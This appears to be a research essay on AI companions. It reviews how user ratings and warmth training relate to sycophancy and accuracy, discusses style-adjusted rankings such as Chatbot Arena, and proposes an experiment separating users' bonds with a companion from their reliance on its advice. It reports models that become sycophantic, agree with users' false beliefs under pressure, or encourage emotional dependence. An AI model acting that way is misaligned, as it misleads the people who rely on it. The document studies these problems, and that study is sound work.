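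OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. According to the company's early assessment, these changes looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they generally do.

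Ratings then influenced the decision to release the model. Users seemed to like the update in a small trial that tracked their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The same kind of bias could have influenced training and then made the result look like an improvement.

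This update is the clearest real case of ratings rewarding the wrong thing, but OpenAI does not compare it with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. The company still considers them useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It decided to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

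### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

Even if ratings favour warmth, accuracy suffers only if warmer models make more mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer and tested them before and after on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. For the training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts the same.

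The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. Statements of closeness to the model did not detectably widen the gap.

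Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether any retraining would have caused a similar rise in errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm versions'. Answer length didn't explain the difference either, since a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for it.

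The cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, for example by being more direct. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) adds a control that uses the original replies with no change of tone. It uses 15,870 conversations from the same source and tests three small models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers averaged across the three models, calculated from the paper's results.

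| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical knowledge | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training lowered the models' scores on these tests, but training on warm replies lowered them no more than training on the original replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. A model trained on long, casual chats may get worse at short factual questions whatever its tone.

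Shi's result does not overturn the earlier one. The models in Shi's study had about 8 billion parameters, whereas the cold control used models with at least 32 billion, and small models seem to lose abilities more easily when retrained. Shi's team also used about ten times as many conversations, and the original replies may have been worse training material than GPT-4o's cold rewrites. Shi's result does suggest that some of the damage found in small models came from the retraining itself.

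Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that were closer to the tests. One version was always warm. The other, which they call adaptive, was warm for emotional support, professional for medicine, direct for mathematics and firm when a user pressed for agreement. Always-warm training did not change the scores of one model, Llama, on misconceptions, trivia and medical knowledge. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Llama's honesty score fell from 50% to 27%, compared with 42% for the adaptive version. In all three models, the adaptive version was more honest than the always-warm one.

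Warmth and accuracy therefore don't have to conflict on ordinary factual questions, but constant warmth seems to make a model somewhat less honest when a user wants a particular answer. Adapting the tone to the request reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate sycophancy. Even the best adaptive version gave the agreeable answer about 90% of the time in a forced-choice test. In a preliminary experiment with one model, Shi and colleagues used an empathy score as the main reward, which is closer to training on ratings. Empathy improved, but factual recall and honesty got worse.

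Larger and newer models may do better. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too cold, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company's internal tests found no increase in flattery. That is encouraging, but a test for flattery would not detect factual errors, such as a wrong answer about blood thinners. None of the models that Ibrahim's or Shi's team retrained is among today's strongest, so the size of the trade-off in current companions is unknown.

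### Adjusting rankings for style

Ratings also determine public rankings of models. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these, a user writes a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site computes its ranking from these votes with the same kind of formula used to train reward models, but it scores each AI model instead of each answer.

In 2024 the site's operators introduced an adjustment for style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated how much an answer's length and formatting affected the votes, and controlling for these effects changed the ranking. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a similar method for estimating which answer an automated judge would prefer if both had the same length.

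The calculation adds a term for style:

log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + *w* × (style of A − style of B)

The weight *w* comes from the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B and usually gives longer answers. If the longer answer would win 57% of votes between two equally good models, A's adjusted win rate is about 53%.

The same method can adjust for some signs of warmth. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds emojis and how positive an answer sounds to the adjustment. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

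These adjustments can overcorrect. Arena acknowledges that positive answers may also tend to be better, in which case treating positivity as style would penalise a model for real quality. Gentleness is part of a good answer to a bereaved user, and an answer about drug interactions may be long because it includes a necessary warning.

Adjusting for length and formatting also doesn't correct for voters' preference for answers they agree with. "Yes, that's safe to take" and "No, that isn't safe to take" have nearly the same length and formatting, and a voter who believes the first will probably vote for it. The adjustment makes the styles comparable but still relies on voters to judge the facts. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Correcting for length would help the short answers,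 but it wouldn't help evaluators notice the errors.

Changing the ranking does not change a reward model that has already learned from the raw votes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a reward model can become significantly biased towards certain formats even when less than 1% of its training data is biased. Developers who train on votes would therefore also have to correct the training data or the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for answers that endorse a user's false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. This requires detecting the agreement reliably, which is difficult when users only hint at what they believe.

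Finally, Arena's voters compare unnamed models in short exchanges, so they have little chance to bond with either one. This keeps long-standing affection out of the votes, but the ranking therefore can't be used to study how affection changes people's ratings. Users who rate their own companion know which one they are rating, and adjusting for length and emojis would not remove the effect of a month of evenings spent with it.

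## How an evaluation can separate closeness from helpfulness

When a user gives an AI companion's answer a thumbs-up after spending evenings with it for a month, she may be judging the answer or expressing affection for the companion. To separate the two, a test has to record how the assistant behaves, how the user feels about it and how good the user's decisions are. Most existing tests record only part of this.

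### What existing tests record

Trust questionnaires and satisfaction scores record what users feel and believe. Khan lists several trust questionnaires that robotics researchers use regularly, such as the Trust Perception Scale-HRI and the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, and argues that no equally established questionnaire exists for bonds. According to a review by Yang and Oshio, which Khan cites, studies of attachment to AI often measure it with questions about trust or competence. A high attachment score in those studies may only mean that users think the system works well.

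People can also rate one adviser more highly than another without being influenced more by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a human adviser or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the three groups. The ratings alone would have made the AI advisers seem more influential than the human ones.

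Companion benchmarks mostly record the model's behaviour. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used language models to turn themes from 53 Reddit posts about companionship with AI into 368 test messages, such as one telling the assistant that nobody else truly understands the user. Another model then checks each reply for traits that encourage companionship, such as flattery or claims to have feelings, and for traits that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting that the user talk to other people. All four models tested showed more of the encouraging traits.

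INTIMA has no human participants and does not check facts. A model that told the woman with the sore back to ask a pharmacist would get credit for maintaining a boundary, and adding a false statement about painkillers wouldn't lower its score. The original test relied on one judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) uses three and takes the most common rating, which should make the scores steadier but doesn't change what they measure.

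In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four AI systems. They counted how often 14 human-like behaviours appeared, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a test with single messages would have missed many of them. The researchers also had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini that showed either many or few of these behaviours. People rated the version with many as more human-like, at 4.0 out of 5 against 3.25. The counts are therefore some evidence of how human-like a system will seem to users, but the researchers did not test whether the conversations left anyone better or worse informed.

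*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate warmth from substance. In it, 28 systems talked to a simulated user who reveals more only when the system has earned it. Some scenarios involve "shared time", such as enthusing about a hobby or passing an idle hour. The most common failure was to offer warmth in place of real support, and systems built for role-play ranked near the bottom. But "substance" here means skilled emotional support, such as knowing when to challenge a user gently, and a system could be excellent at this and still get facts wrong, for example about drug interactions.

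In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 conversations and asked 628 Americans, then 3,646 people in four countries, to read some of them and rate the chatbot. Readers found chatbots with companion-like behaviours slightly less likeable and had slightly less cognitive trust in them. The largest drops tended to come when the chatbot claimed a relationship with the user, for example by calling them "my darling". But users in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues liked the relationship-seeking versions more. Although the two studies tested different behaviours, it seems unsafe to infer how users feel from the reactions of people who only read the conversations.

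Other recent benchmarks also focus on the model. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes pass-or-fail criteria for emotional dependence, one of which is whether a model suggests that it shares memories with the user. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests for harms that develop over several turns and uses the failures to train a system that detects such harms.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is the best existing example of measuring closeness and overreliance separately. In this trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the model remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a long questionnaire. Participants rated how close they felt to it. At the end, they did an unrelated task, suggesting new uses for a household object with the AI's help, and believed that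 their bonus depended partly on the suggestions being plausible. Some of the AI's suggestions were impossible, and the researchers counted how many of those suggestions participants accepted.

| Study | Model's behaviour | Users' feelings | Users' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaffee and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | In one check of the method | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No, the user is simulated | No |
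| Anthis and colleagues | Set in advance | No, only readers' impressions | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Set in advance | Yes | Well-being, but not whether advice was right |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Set in advance | Yes | Impossible suggestions accepted |

### Creating a bond without changing the advice

To test the whole argument, an experiment would have to vary shared experience, reliability and feedback independently. Suppose participants watch one episode of a television series a day for five days, with a two-minute break every ten minutes. In the shared group, the assistant follows the episode and uses the breaks to talk about what just happened. In the comparison group, it talks for equally long and just as warmly about a different series that the participant already knows, so these participants have the conversation without a co-attender.

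The comparison matters because spending time with an assistant can create closeness by itself. Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated contact affected closeness more than personalisation did, and that it also affected how competent and useful the AI seemed. People who discuss another series will therefore probably bond with the assistant too. Adding a third group, who watch alone and meet the assistant only when the advice begins, would show how much closeness comes from conversation of any kind.

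The assistant's remarks must also be equally clever in both groups. Otherwise participants could reasonably infer that the assistant with better remarks knows more, as people might have done with the robot dog that reacted correctly to the cubes. Before the experiment, outside readers could rate samples of the remarks for insight. Afterwards, researchers could apply the labels from INTIMA or the test of human-like behaviours to the conversations to check that the two assistants were equally warm.

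On the sixth day, everyone answers 60 difficult questions about subjects unrelated to the series, each with two possible answers. In the learning phase that follows, the assistant gives its advice on 30 of them. It is right on 27 (90%) for half of the participants and on 18 (60%) for the other half. Half of each group learn the correct answer after every question, and the others never do.

The remaining 30 questions form the test, which has the same structure for everyone and gives no feedback. The assistant contradicts ten of the participant's correct answers and ten wrong ones, and agrees with another ten correct answers. Without this common test, an assistant that was right 90% of the time would give only three wrong answers in 30 questions, too few to measure how readily people follow wrong advice. Some participants may notice that the assistant has got worse, so the researchers should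 mix the three types of question and keep the test short.

Researchers write every answer in advance, in a correct and an incorrect version of similar length and confidence, so that all groups see the same words. A model that generated its answers live might flatter the participants who had been friendliest to it or explain its answers to them more fully. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly, so even small differences in explanation could affect the result.

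Jones and colleagues used one-line hints with fixed wording, and these persuaded far fewer people than conversations did. A short paragraph of reasons would be a reasonable compromise. It would still leave out the references to the user's life that companions make when giving advice, but a later experiment could add those.

Researchers have already used parts of this design. *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp, who varied how human an adviser looked and whether its advice was good or mixed. People requested more advice from the good advisers, regardless of how human those advisers looked. Manor and colleagues varied attentiveness and competence, Jones and colleagues varied accuracy and feedback, and Pescetelli and Yeung showed that feedback can change which advisers people trust. No experiment seems to have combined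 these factors with a shared experience that reveals nothing about the assistant's knowledge.

### Measuring the bond, trust and decisions

The bond questionnaire should contain no questions about trust. Participants could rate statements such as "I would miss this companion" and "I enjoyed its company". They should complete it before the assistant gives any advice, because winning money with its help may make them like it more. Repeating the questionnaire after the learning phase would show whether the assistant's mistakes made participants like it less, which none of the bonding experiments with human partners could show.

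An evaluation can supplement the questionnaire by measuring behaviour. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to the AI at the end of the study, although this took extra time. About 44% did so, and they reported much more sadness about parting than the others (66 out of 100, against 36). But closeness isn't the only reason people say goodbye. The most distant version of the model also received many goodbyes, perhaps out of politeness, and on average the relationship-seeking versions received no more than the distant ones. An evaluation could instead ask participants how much of their payment they would give up to watch another episode with the same companion, much as Jolly's participants gave up money to watch clips with a partner.

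An evaluation would best measure cognitive trust with a concrete question: "If you asked it ten more questions like these, how many would it get right?" Evaluators can compare the answer directly with the assistant's record of 90% or 60%. A user who expects nine right answers from the 60% assistant is overconfident in it, regardless of how she feels about its company.

Participants should earn money for each correct final answer and be able to pay a small fee to check the assistant's advice against a reference source. The researchers record who checks, how often each person follows right and wrong advice, and how many final answers are correct. They can calculate sensitivity and bias, as defined earlier, from the rates of following right and wrong advice, but they still need to score accuracy separately.

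### How strongly reliance responds to reliability

The most direct test of the argument is the difference in reliance between the 90% assistant and the 60% one. A well-calibrated user should rely more on the better assistant. If shared experience interferes with calibration, this difference will be smaller in the shared-experience group.

Let *F*90 and *F*60 be the percentages of wrong test answers that people follow from each assistant. Then:

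loss of responsiveness = (*F*90 − *F*60 in the comparison group) − (*F*90 − *F*60 in the shared group)

The table gives invented results for a comparison group and two possible shared groups.

| Group | Wrong answers followed, 90% assistant | Wrong answers followed, 60% assistant | Difference | Loss of responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50% | 35% | 15 points | – |
| Shared, reliance rises equally | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 0 points |
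| Shared, reliance responds less | 52% | 47% | 5 points | 10 points |

Where reliance rises equally, the bond makes people follow more wrong answers from both assistants, but they still distinguish between the two as well as before. In the last row, the bond mainly keeps the bad assistant's record from reducing people's reliance on it. The robot dog experiment suggests this second pattern. Researchers should report both the average rise in reliance and the loss of responsiveness, for right answers as well as wrong ones.

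Percentages can mislead here because a follow-rate can't go above 100%. Suppose a better record raises the share of wrong answers people follow from 50% to 84%, which is one standard deviation on the bell curve. If a bond shifts everyone up by another standard deviation, the same improvement in the record raises the share from 84% to 98%. The difference shrinks from 34 points to 14, although people respond to the record just as strongly on the underlying scale. The analysis should therefore use both percentages and the underlying scale. A smaller difference that appears only in percentages near 100% is weak evidence of worse calibration.

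Feedback also changes what the experiment can show. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback relied about equally on assistants with good and bad records, so there was little response to the record for a bond to weaken. For such participants, the more informative result is whether the shared group follows more wrong answers overall.

### Swapping the assistant

Even a careful experiment of this kind leaves it uncertain whether people rely on the assistant because it is the one they know or because five evenings of shared television put them in a trusting mood. In a *swap test*, everyone goes through the shared phase, then receives the same written answers from either the familiar assistant or an unfamiliar one with a new name and voice. If people follow more wrong answers from the familiar assistant, their history with it must be affecting how much they rely on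 it.

Familiarity without shared attention could have the same effect, so the comparison group's assistant should be swapped too. The evaluation can then test whether the swap matters more to people who watched the series with the assistant. The swap should happen before participants have seen the assistant's track record. Otherwise they would have good evidence about the familiar assistant and none about the new one, and preferring the familiar one might be reasonable.

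*Migratable AI* (Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues, 2020) is a partial precedent. In the study, 72 people acted out a trip to a job interview, talking first to a home assistant, then to a receptionist robot and finally to a screen in the waiting room. The later devices either kept the first one's face and voice or had their own. Independently, they either remembered what the participant had said, such as a preferred drink, or had to ask again. Keeping the same face and voice raised reported trust and ratings of competence, and so did remembering what the participant had said.

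The researchers also had participants play a game in which tokens were worth twice as much to the other player. When the information had carried over, the tokens participants gave and those they expected to receive totaled about 4.0 out of 8, compared with 2.6 when it had not. The game measures whether people expect generosity, which is closer to affective trust than to cognitive trust. None of the devices gave advice that could be right or wrong.

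An evaluation could build on this study by varying identity and memory separately. A stranger could know everything that happened in the series, while the familiar companion has forgotten it. Memory is partly a sign of competence, since remembering a drink order is useful. If users still follow the familiar voice after it has forgotten their evenings together, competence is a less likely explanation.

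Researchers could also use the swap test with people who already have an AI companion. Although they can't randomly assign someone a two-year relationship, they can randomly assign whether each answer comes from the user's own companion or an unfamiliar AI. They would need the company's cooperation and the user's informed consent to receive some wrong answers.

### Blind scoring and later outcomes

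Fixed answers make the experiment easier to interpret but less realistic. In a second stage, participants could ask the assistant their own questions and talk freely. A bond might then change the advice itself, for instance because users tell the assistant more. To test this, independent raters should score the advice without knowing which group it came from.

For medical questions, the scorers would be pharmacists or doctors. They would see the user's question and the assistant's answer, with names, greetings and references to the series removed. They would judge whether the answer was correct and whether it left out a necessary warning, and separately note whether the user had supplied the relevant facts, such as the other tablets she takes. At least two people should score each answer, so that the researchers can report how often the scorers agree.

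The readers in the study by Anthis and colleagues were outsiders of this kind, but they rated their feelings about the chatbot instead of checking its answers. Their ratings show why scorers need a narrow task. If emotional language lowers outsiders' opinion of a chatbot, a scorer asked for a general impression might mark down a correct answer for sounding too affectionate.

Later outcomes would show whether the advice helped in practice. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Researchers could contact participants after a month to ask what they did, and collect independent evidence where possible, such as whether a repair held or an application succeeded. Researchers should plant wrong answers only in harmless quizzes, so at this stage the assistant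 must give the best advice it can.

Outcomes are a noisier measure of advice quality than scores, because good advice can end badly and many people never act on what they are told. Bad advice about drug interactions often causes no visible harm, so a pharmacist's judgement of the advice is better evidence than the user's health. Outcomes are most useful for decisions whose effects show up soon.

### How many people the experiment needs

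Suppose the comparison group follows 40% of wrong answers and the shared group follows 50%. If each person makes one decision, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With *p*₁ = 0.4 and *p*₂ = 0.5, the result is about 385 people per group, or 770 in total.

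The loss of responsiveness is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences. It involves four groups, each with its own random error, so the terms in square brackets roughly double. Detecting a 10-point loss takes about 770 people per group, or nearly 3,100 in total.

An evaluation needs far fewer people if each person makes several decisions. If each person faces *m* wrong answers, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of the same person's decisions, the required number of people is multiplied by [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*. The table assumes that *ρ* is 0.2.

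| Wrong answers per person | People per group to detect 40% against 50% | People per group to detect a 10-point loss of responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 770 |
| 5 | 139 | 277 |
| 10 | 108 | 216 |
| 20 | 93 | 185 |

The gain soon levels off, because the twentieth decision by a generally trusting person adds little information beyond the first nineteen. If people were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.5, the study would still need 423 people per group to detect the loss of responsiveness, even with ten wrong answers per person. Researchers should estimate the correlation in a pilot study before they settle on a number. They should also draw the questions from a large pool, so that the result doesn't depend on ten unusual ones.

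With ten wrong answers each, the four groups that receive feedback would need about 860 people altogether, and the four without feedback would bring the total to about 1,730. That is enough to measure the loss of responsiveness separately with and without feedback. Detecting a 10-point difference between those two losses, which would show that feedback changes the effect of the bond, would take about 3,450 people.

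For comparison, Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.30 after correcting for multiple tests. The difference between 40% and 50% is a smaller effect, with a *d* of about 0.2. On the assumptions used in the table, a loss of responsiveness would have to be about 37 points for an experiment as small as the one by Manor and colleagues to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Their result may still be true, but the small sample is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

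The swap test needs fewer participants if each person receives answers from both the familiar assistant and the stranger, because each person then serves as their own comparison. With five wrong answers from each assistant and the same correlation, about 62 people would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. Testing whether that difference is 10 points larger in the shared group than in the comparison group would take about 123 people in each group. However, people who meet both assistants may guess what the researchers are testing. Giving each person only one assistant avoids this but takes more people.

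### Whether the bond caused the change

Suppose the shared-experience group reports a stronger bond and also follows more wrong answers. This would not show that the bond caused the extra reliance, even with *mediation analysis*, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The researchers randomly assigned the shared experience but only measured the bond, and people who are trusting by nature may both bond more easily and follow more advice.

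In an invented example of the problem, half of each group is trusting and half is wary. In the comparison group, trusting people rate their bond at 60 out of 100 and follow 60% of wrong answers, while wary people rate it at 30 and follow 40%. The shared experience raises everyone's bond rating by 6 points. It also raises the share of wrong answers they follow by 4 percentage points, but only because the assistant's remarks about the series made it sound clever.

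Within each group, a 30-point stronger bond goes with a 20-point higher follow-rate. A standard mediation analysis would multiply the 6-point rise in the bond by 20/30 and get 4 points, so it would attribute the whole effect to the bond, even though the bond did not affect the follow-rate. The same caution applies to Kirk and colleagues' finding that people who were sadder about parting from the AI were also keener on AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this link as associative.

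A better approach is to create the bond in more than one way. If watching together, exchanging personal stories and playing a cooperative game all raise reliance in proportion to the closeness they create, any explanation other than closeness would have to account for all three results. The swap test also helps because it randomly changes the adviser after the bond has formed.

### Who takes part and who stays

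Surveys of existing companion users can't show whether closeness increases trust, since people who already trust AI may be more likely to seek its company. Random assignment solves this problem, but members of the public paid to watch television with an AI may react quite differently from people who chose a companion because they were lonely. The experiment should recruit both kinds of people and randomly assign each kind to groups separately, so that researchers can compare the effects on each.

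Five days may be too short to detect some effects. In the four-week trial, people's view of the AI as a friend or a tool had settled by the end of the first week, but their sadness about parting kept growing. A short experiment could therefore miss the later consequences of a bond. If it found no effect on reliance, that would be weak evidence about people who had used a companion for a year.

Longer studies lose more people, and this dropout can create a false effect. For example, 20 of 100 people in the shared group might find the companion irritating and leave. If they would have followed 30% of its wrong answers and the other 80 follow 45%, the true average for the group is 42%, but the researchers measure 45%. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of participants for four weeks, so dropout of this size is avoidable. Researchers should report how many people leave each group and pay those who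 stop watching to come back for the final test.

### The ethics of creating attachment

If an experiment creates a bond between participants and an AI, it also has to end that bond. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who increasingly wanted the AI while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more person would show this pattern. If shared television had a similar effect, nearly 40 of the roughly 860 people in the shared half of the full experiment would develop it because of the study. Participants should hear about this risk before they agree to take part, even though the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis.

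Researchers have already used several precautions. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions. Afterwards they explained the study to everyone, including those who had left early, and let participants have their data deleted. In a study of bonds, researchers could also tell people from the start when the companion will disappear, offer them a chance to say goodbye and contact them a few weeks later. They would have to tell participants which answers had been wrong, since people might otherwise keep believing those answers.

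### Scoring companionship as a benefit

Company can be worth having for its own sake. A user who enjoys her evenings more because of an AI companion has gained something, even if it teaches her nothing. An evaluation would miss this benefit if it counted every sign of closeness as a risk. But counting closeness as helpfulness would repeat the mistake of treating a thumbs-up as proof that an answer helped.

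Enjoyment, loneliness and well-being therefore need their own scores. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial designed to measure them separately. It tested whether an AI well-being companion improved college students' well-being, protected it from declining, or both. The timing of the measurements also matters. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions slightly improved people's mood after conversations, by 2.5 points out of 100, but had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health after a month.

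*From Reliance to Overreliance* makes a related distinction between emotional overreliance, which concerns how people use a companion, and relational harm, which concerns how that use affects them. Someone might turn to a companion for comfort every night without being harmed. She might also depend on it for comfort but check everything it tells her about medicines.

Separate scores can show a developer which part of a product needs to change. Suppose one companion makes evenings much more enjoyable but leads users to accept more wrong medical answers, while another is dull and has no effect on their decisions. Both could get the same combined score. With separate scores, the developer would have reason to keep the first companion's conversation about television but have it show a pharmacist's reference page whenever someone asks about medication.
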